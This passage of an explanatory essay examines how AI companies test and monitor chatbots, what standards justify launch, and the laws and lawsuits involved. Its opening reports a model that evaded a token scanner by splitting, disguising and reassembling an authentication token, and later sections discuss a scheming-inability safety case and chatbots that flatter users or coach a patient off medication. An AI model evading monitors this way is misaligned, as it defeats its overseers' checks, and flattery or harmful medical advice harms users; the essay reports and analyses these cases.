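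### How companies find harms after launch

Monitoring can work quickly because the company already has the conversations, but it has to cover more than one action at a time. In another incident with OpenAI's long-running model, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them when it ran its code, so the scanner never detected the whole token. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI's new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause it.

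Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations actively monitored the AI systems they had in use, and only 9% of small firms did. Even good monitoring misses what people do away from the screen. A transcript may show that a chatbot advised someone to stop taking a medicine, but usually not whether they stopped. Monitoring can also intrude on privacy. Anthropic required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and said the policy had real costs for its business.

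User complaints can reveal a fault that the company wasn't monitoring for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) examines why complaints about the GPT-4o update were so effective. The fault seemed to affect everyone, so people with very different interests could find examples, and many were funny or shocking enough to spread. A fault that affects a small group, or that nobody can show in a screenshot, gets much less attention.

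Ordinary posts can also contain early signs of a change in use. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year before. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, where posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Someone tracking the forum could have seen this almost as it happened. The posts can't show how common such use was or whether GPT-4o caused the increase, but they would have been a good reason to start testing for emotional reliance.

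Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic method: people who think an AI system has harmed them send reports to one place, and staff look for patterns across the reports. The US system for reporting vaccine side effects works this way. If a condition appears more often than usual, as heart muscle inflammation did after COVID-19 vaccination, officials investigate. Suppose a chatbot company normally gets 400 reports a month of replies that encourage users to cut off their families. If reports arrive independently, the number will usually vary by about 20 either way. Even though no single report proved anything, a rise to 480 after an update would be very unlikely to be chance.

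Relatives could report too, which matters when the user can't see the problem or has died. Organisations other than the developer can run a reporting system. A hospital that uses AI to write up appointments, for example, could collect its doctors' corrections and discover that the software often gets medicine schedules wrong. But Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system in mainstream use for AI. Such a system would still miss people who don't recognise that they have been harmed, and it couldn't measure the harm rate, because nobody knows what share of cases people report. A newspaper story about chatbots and families could also raise the number of reports to 480 without any change in the model.

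Public databases of AI incidents are much less sensitive. They mostly collect news stories about every kind of AI system. Williams and Scurrell cite a count of 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, and consider these counts severe underestimates. By comparison, the single chatbot in the example above produces 10,000 cases of one rare fault every day.

Outside auditors are less likely than the company's own staff to overlook a harm to spare the company embarrassment. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) explains that what auditors can find depends on what they can see. Academic researchers and campaign groups can usually only send inputs to a product and study its outputs. Auditors whom the company trusts may also see documents and testing methods, and regulators may see internal records. An auditor who can't read real conversations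 has to guess how people use the product, as testers do before launch.

Auditors also need to agree on what they are measuring. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial differences in how often the program wrongly labelled people as high risk. The developer replied that its scores met a different standard of fairness, which requires a given score to mean the same risk for every group. The two sides reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Auditors could easily disagree in the same way about whether a chatbot is "too agreeable".

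### Dependence that develops over months

All these methods work best when a harm happens at a particular moment. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may develop over months, through conversations that each look acceptable. Williams and Scurrell argue that checking the content of replies before release can't detect such a harm, even in principle, because no single reply contains it. The same goes for the loss of skills that people stop practising because AI does the work. Williams and Scurrell suspect this loss matters most for people still learning those skills, but say nobody has yet shown it.

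For a harm that develops slowly, the exposure formula should count people instead of conversations. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users would become dependent on a chatbot within six months. With 1.2 billion weekly users, a stage that releases to 1% of them reaches 12 million people, and about 12,000 of those would become dependent, which is plenty for a study. But if the stage lasts a week, hardly any of the 12,000 will have become dependent by its end, so the company will see nothing wrong.

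Frequent launches make it hard to tell which model contributed to a user's dependence. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so someone who became dependent over six months might have talked to three different models. A company could keep a randomly chosen group of users on an older version, or turn off the chatbot's memory of their earlier conversations, and compare them with everyone else after six months. This would also help show whether the chatbot had caused the dependence, which OpenAI's month-long study of users could not do. The company would have replaced the model by the time it had the results, but it could still use them to design later ones.

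Williams and Scurrell suggest measuring, for example, how long people take to end a conversation, how often they come back and how much of their social contact is with AI. A company already records the first two, but its managers may welcome a rise in them. More frequent return visits helped the GPT-4o update win its A/B test. The company has to ask users to find out whether they are seeing less of their friends.

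A company also has to ask the right people. Williams and Scurrell expect the risk that AI will replace human company to be highest among teenagers and older people, while the staff who test models are mostly technical professionals between those ages. Nobody has tested this proposal against data on harm, but a company's own staff would represent both groups badly. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions. They calculate from the same survey that about a fifth of those users spent at least as much time with AI as with friends.

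A company that finds users depend on its model can't fix the problem by restoring an older version, as OpenAI did with the flattery, because those users may suffer when the model disappears. TechRadar reports that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-5.6 on 23 December 2026, some users called the change "painful". The retirement of GPT-4o had provoked a similar backlash. Many of the complaints about GPT-5.6 concerned its writing or its usefulness for security research, so they are poor evidence of how many people were emotionally dependent on it. The company would have to reduce dependent users' reliance gradually, and the number of days until the fix would include their recovery time.

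## What counts as enough testing

A company can always run another test or extend a limited release by a month, so it needs a rule for when it has done enough. It could launch once it has done the tests it planned, once the product meets a set threshold, or once the product is no worse than the one it replaces. It could also require a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, or do only what the law requires. Each of these standards would let some harmful products through.

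### The planned tests were done

The simplest rule is to write a test plan, carry it out and launch. This stops staff from dropping an inconvenient test at the last minute, but it doesn't specify what the plan should contain or which results are good enough. OpenAI ran its usual tests on the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and none of them measured flattery.

xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 shows how little outsiders learn from an assurance that a company has done its tests. The company published no system card with the model. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that xAI did not answer questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, a competitor,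 called the lack of reporting "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for extra safeguards.

Two odd faults appeared soon after Grok 4 launched. The model has no surname, so when asked for one, it searched the web and found a meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". An earlier version had used that name the week before while praising Hitler. When asked for its opinion on a subject, Grok 4 also sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinion first. Tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks would have caught neither fault, but asking the model its surname once with web search on might have caught the first. xAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions.

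If a company publishes its test plan, outsiders can at least point out what is missing. xAI agreed to be more open about its risk assessments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but companies often make such promises without showing whether they have kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 companies, not including xAI, that made eight promises to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no items and searched for evidence on each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

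The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teaming had covered every risk on the White House's list. Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required a company to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Both had made safety assessments part of their preparations for launch. Inflection scored only 37% overall but passed this item, which OpenAI failed.

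A failed item means only that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise. The promises were also worded so vaguely that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the items. Some companies got full marks for labelling AI-made pictures and sound because they made no models that produce either. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than safety. But if a company won't show whether its safety team has any authority, the public has to take its test plan on trust too.

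### The product met a set threshold

A company can decide what score a product needs before seeing its test results. This is a clear improvement because staff can't adjust the pass mark to fit the results. It works badly when the pass mark is too easy or when a harm has no pass mark.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December 2025, has two thresholds for launching a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half of the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49% of these tests would pass.

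The limit for restricted questions is also loose. If a model answers 4% of them, someone who asks 50 has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.96^50 ≈ 0.87), assuming the attempts are independent. Making a weapon takes many steps, so one answer may be useless, but the average rate is still a poor measure of the risk from a user who keeps trying.

xAI set no threshold for sexual images of real people. The framework includes a general policy of refusing requests that show clear criminal intent and risk severe harm to others, but its tests concern weapons, cyberattacks, dishonesty and flattery. Musk posted Grok's picture of him in a bikini one day after the date on the document. Grok could have met both thresholds while it produced millions of sexualised images. xAI also left itself room to launch a model that does badly on a benchmark, if it expects the benefits to outweigh the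 risks.

A company can also meet a threshold without solving the problem behind it. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom, the British media regulator, that it would review users' reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Ofcom's *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* reports that X's first quarterly figures met these targets. But the targets measured how quickly X reviewed reports, not whether its decisions were right, and Ofcom still doubted that X was taking down illegal content effectively.

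OpenAI sets out its thresholds for severe harm in its Preparedness Framework. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined the April 2025 version and separated what it requires from what it only requests, encourages or allows. They compared it with MIT researchers' list of 24 AI risk categories and found that OpenAI had prioritized testing in only three, and only for some of the risks in each. The other 21 included misinformation, toxic content and overreliance on AI.

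OpenAI left these harms out on purpose. Its framework prioritizes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Emotional dependence that builds over months would not qualify as instantaneous and would be hard to measure. OpenAI can still test for such harms outside the framework. Coggins and colleagues note that it tested its o3 model for hallucinations, bias and deception, among other things.

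The framework also leaves the final decision with the chief executive. The chief executive or a deputy appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards. The chief executive can reject the group's advice or decide without asking for it. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. A failed threshold therefore stops a launch only if the chief executive or the board acts on it.

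Two of the paper's criticisms are weaker. Coggins and colleagues write that Sam Altman helps to lead the board committee, but they rely on OpenAI's announcement of the committee's formation in 2024. Altman has since left, and Zico Kolter now chairs it. They also argue that by removing the "medium" risk label, OpenAI encourages the launch of models with that level of risk. OpenAI explained that the label had played no part in its work, so removing it does little to encourage such launches. Their main conclusion, that the framework guarantees nothing, still holds. But a policy without guarantees can influence a launch. In 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's release to strengthen its protections against cyberattacks, one of the risks that the framework tracks.

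### The product is no worse than the one it replaces

A company may find it easier to compare a new product with the one it replaces than to decide how much harm is acceptable. People already use the old product, so replacing it with a safer one should reduce harm. This comparison seems to have worked for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

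The standard fails for a new kind of product because there is no predecessor to compare it with. Before December 2025, X users couldn't edit each other's photographs with Grok inside X. If xAI had compared only the harms it already measured, it would have found no decline, because those harms didn't include the new one. If it had counted the new harm, even one sexual image would have made the product worse than before, so the feature would have failed the standard however strong its safeguards were. xAI would have needed another way to decide how much protection was enough.

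Small declines in safety can also accumulate. GPT-4o had five updates in about a year. If each of five updates raised the rate of some harm by 20%, the harm would become about two and a half times as common as at the start (1.2^5 ≈ 2.5), even though no version was much worse than the one before it.

The company would probably miss each step. By Kaur's method for comparing two models, it would need about 34,000 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 1 in 100 to 1.2 in 100. A company can protect itself with little extra effort by also comparing every candidate with one old version kept as a fixed reference. The total increase after five updates is much easier to detect than any single step.

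Companies also compare themselves with their competitors. Coggins and colleagues point to a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with similarly dangerous abilities. OpenAI may do so only if it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

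A reasonable argument for this clause is that one company's refusal protects people much less if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Anthropic argued along these lines about Claude Fable 5 when it showed that less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. But the clause could let the least careful company lower the standard for all the others, one after another. The argument also makes little sense for harms to a product's own users. If ChatGPT persuades someone to stop taking a medicine, it doesn't help them that a different chatbot would have done the same.

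### A written argument shows that the remaining risk is acceptable

In a safety case, a developer states exactly what it claims about a product's safety, argues for that claim and gives evidence for each step of the argument. Readers can then look for the weakest step, which is much harder to do with a collection of test scores.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had expert stealth and understood its own situation well enough. DeepMind used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* praised DeepMind for stating the argument clearly and publishing the tests.

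An assessment of DeepMind's tests found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini could not reliably do the tasks DeepMind had set. It found weak support for the broader claim that Gemini lacked these abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best, and the tests of its awareness covered only a few kinds of behaviour. It was also unclear whether the claim applied to the model alone or to the model with its tools and memory.

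DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers defined it as losses of more than $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. The case covered use inside the company, but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on Gemini's release. DeepMind may have meant it only as research.

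The reviewers' most important argument is that a company can't justify deploying a system capable of severe harm by testing the product alone. Makers of aircraft, cars, nuclear plants and medical devices must also provide evidence about their organisation and procedures. The reviewers give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The quality of the code mattered, but so did the way the firm installed it and the lack of a control to stop it.

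The same reasoning applies to Grok. A product test in the autumn of 2025 could have shown that Grok complied with requests to undress people in images. Finding out that management was failing to act on its safety staff's warnings would have required examining the company, and would have been more useful than another thousand test images.

The reviewers argue by analogy with older industries and limit their claim to systems that could cause severe harm. They don't show that a change to ChatGPT's tone needs the same treatment. If every review took four person-months, as this one did, a company that updates its chatbot every two or three months would need at least one or two people reviewing full time. It would also have to hold back each update until its review was finished.

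A shorter argument could still have helped with the GPT-4o update. Suppose OpenAI had required one page explaining why the update would not harm users by agreeing with them too readily. The writer would have looked for an evaluation of sycophancy and found none. They would have had to rely on the A/B test, which measured whether people liked the replies, and explain why the testers' unease didn't matter. OpenAI might still have launched the update, but the missing evaluation would have been hard to overlook.

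A safety case is least reliable when it contains a false assumption that nobody questions, or leaves out a harm. For example, an excellent argument that a model can't scheme has no bearing on whether it will generate sexual images. The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to launch, so they may notice evidence that the system is safe more readily than evidence that it isn't. The reviewers therefore set out to show that the system was unsafe. They also recommend that every safety case state what observation would invalidate it, since developers keep trying to improve some of the abilities that a safety case assumes a model lacks.

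### The law was obeyed

Obeying the law is the only one of these standards that someone outside the company can enforce. Some of the laws were written mainly for catastrophes and others for more ordinary harms to the public. The table shows the state of the law in December 2026.

| Law | In force | Testing before launch | Outside review | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Requires evaluation, including adversarial tests | Not in the Act itself, but in a voluntary code, with exceptions | The code calls for adequate resources, with no number |
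| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The company must publish and follow its own policy and report its assessments | Not required, but the company must disclose its use | No requirement |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | No requirement |
| EU Digital Services Act, for very large platforms | Yes | Requires a risk assessment before critical new features | Annual audit | Compliance staff need enough resources, with no number |
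| UK Online Safety Act | Yes | Requires a risk assessment before significant changes | Only if Ofcom orders it | No number |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Since December 2026 | A ban, not a testing duty | No requirement | No requirement |

None of these laws sets a minimum number of safety staff. A company with a two-person safety team could comply with any of them if it did the required work in some other way.

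### Laws written for catastrophes

The EU AI Act has the most direct testing duty. Article 55 requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks it finds. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health and fundamental rights, so the duties may also cover some everyday harms that occur on a very large scale.

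OpenAI has signed a voluntary code of practice that adds detail, and xAI has signed its chapter on safety and security. Signatories agree to assess a model's systemic risks before launch. They also agree to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must always examine four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of these, manipulation is the closest to what went wrong with GPT-4o.

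California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer has to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. When it launches a new frontier model, it also has to publish a summary of its assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. But the company chooses its own tests and thresholds. xAI says that its framework, which sets a pass mark of 50% for dishonesty, complies with the law. Companies also have a reason to make few firm commitments, because they can be penalized for breaking them. xAI's framework describes thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize".

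The framework quotes the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

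The words "single incident" exclude most of the harms that a consumer chatbot causes. Even a rare fault in a popular chatbot can harm thousands of people a day, but if each person were harmed in a separate conversation, the total would probably never count as catastrophic. Grok's sexual images don't fit the definition either.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final form closely follows SB 53, so it shares these limits. A state could go further by requiring outside audits, which is the provision to look for in Illinois' SB 315.

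### Laws written for everyday harms

Laws on online platforms address harms closer to those of consumer AI. Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks of their service every year, and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. An outside auditor must check their compliance every year. Each platform also needs a compliance department that is independent of its operational staff and has enough authority and resources, though the Act sets no figure for those resources.

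The UK's Online Safety Act requires a service to assess the risk of illegal content before it makes a significant change to its design. In October 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants, an ordinary consumer feature, before launching it.

A company can complete a risk assessment without testing how the product responds to harmful requests. But the duty to do the assessment makes someone consider a new feature before launch, and it covers the kind of product that is hard to assess by comparison with an older version.

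The EU's ban on AI nudification tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, covers only one harm. But it forbids the product outright, so a company can't defend itself by showing that it filled in the right forms. In practice, the developer of an image generator still has to test whether its tool will undress people, because it can't otherwise know whether it complies.

### The investigations of Grok

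X had to follow the Digital Services Act throughout the period when Grok's account produced sexual images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarises a forthcoming study of the risk reports X has filed under the Act. None of X's three annual reports assessed Grok or even mentioned it as a potential risk.

Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and found three variants of Grok. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a system related to it, so X should have included it. Her argument is strongest for Grok's account on X, which took requests from X's users and posted the pictures there. X might argue that Grok was a separate service belonging to a different company, and the Commission has not yet ruled on this.

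The reports also understated the risks they did cover. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a low risk because X had controls in place. Most of what X wrote about protecting minors concerned age checks and children's access to the platform, but age checks can't protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads.

Vergnolle says Grok produced at least 23,000 items of child sexual abuse material. That overstates the evidence, because the number is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of sexualised images of children, not a count of illegal ones. Her finding about the reports doesn't depend on the number.

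She also contrasts xAI's two or three safety staff with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in late 2025, or about 28 to 42 million users for each member of staff. No law sets a minimum ratio of safety staff to users, so the Commission would have to show that X had failed to assess or reduce a risk.

The Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, almost a year after the images spread. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs a new ban when it has not yet enforced its existing law. She is right that an unenforced duty gives a company little reason to test. But the ban also covers tools that don't belong to a very large platform, such as a small nudification app, and the platforms' duty to assess risks does not cover those tools.

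In Britain, Ofcom has gathered most of its evidence on X, including how X assessed the risk of illegal content. By October 2026 it had not decided whether X had broken the law. If it has reasonable grounds to think X did, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision.

Because of a gap in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots, Ofcom could investigate the Grok account on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. It still secured changes by talking to the company, now called SpaceXAI. The company first blocked requests in the app for images of real people in revealing clothes. It later stopped UK users from making pornographic images there and from having sexually explicit conversations with its companion chatbots. These changes reduce harm now, but they don't settle whether X should have assessed Grok before launch.

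### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Courts may end up deciding what counts as enough testing for harms that no testing law covers. OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits over suicides, mental health crises and violence. The claims are unproven, and OpenAI disputes many of them.

The best-known case of allegedly rushed testing concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His parents allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to launch ahead of Google in May 2024. They also say that ChatGPT validated their son's most self-destructive thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports OpenAI's reply that any harm resulted at least partly from Raine's misuse or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT.

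Even if the parents prove that OpenAI rushed the tests, that won't necessarily show that longer tests would have prevented their son's death. Another two months of testing with single questions might never have revealed how the model behaved in long conversations about suicide. The parents' case would be stronger if they could show that staff knew of the danger and had a practical way to test for it. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has said that some harms to vulnerable users were foreseen. Whether a harm was known could therefore matter as much in court as it does in testing. That may also tempt companies to put fewer warnings in writing, which would make their launches less safe.

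In a lawsuit from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan use OpenAI's own rules as the standard. They allege that GPT-4o wrote their daughter, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, a schedule for reducing her seizure medicine from 400 milligrams to nothing in about 25 days, and advised her not to tell her doctor. She died in February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the parents' lawyers point out that OpenAI's Model Spec firmly forbids the model to reproduce copyrighted text but lets users override its guidance on medical advice. They argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and should have built one for prescriptions. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since withdrawn the model. It had not yet answered in court when the article appeared.

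Thirty complaints filed in September 2026 concern what OpenAI did after launch. Survivors of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI's investigators wanted to warn the police about the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT, and that public relations staff overruled them. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this account. The company has asked the court to dismiss seven earlier lawsuits over the shooting, arguing that they would be better heard in British Columbia.

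Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate lawsuits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so the complaints are not eight independent assessments of ChatGPT. The states allege that OpenAI put profit before safety and misled people about the risks, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it had added protections for different age groups.

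The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, under which a company's statements about its product matter as much as its tests. A company that did very little testing could reduce its legal risk under that law by openly saying so. But the states also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, and that accusation concerns the danger itself. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT deals with young users, impose penalties and award damages.

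These cases will take time, and some concern a model that OpenAI has already withdrawn. The lawsuits over deaths have reached court in San Francisco, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.
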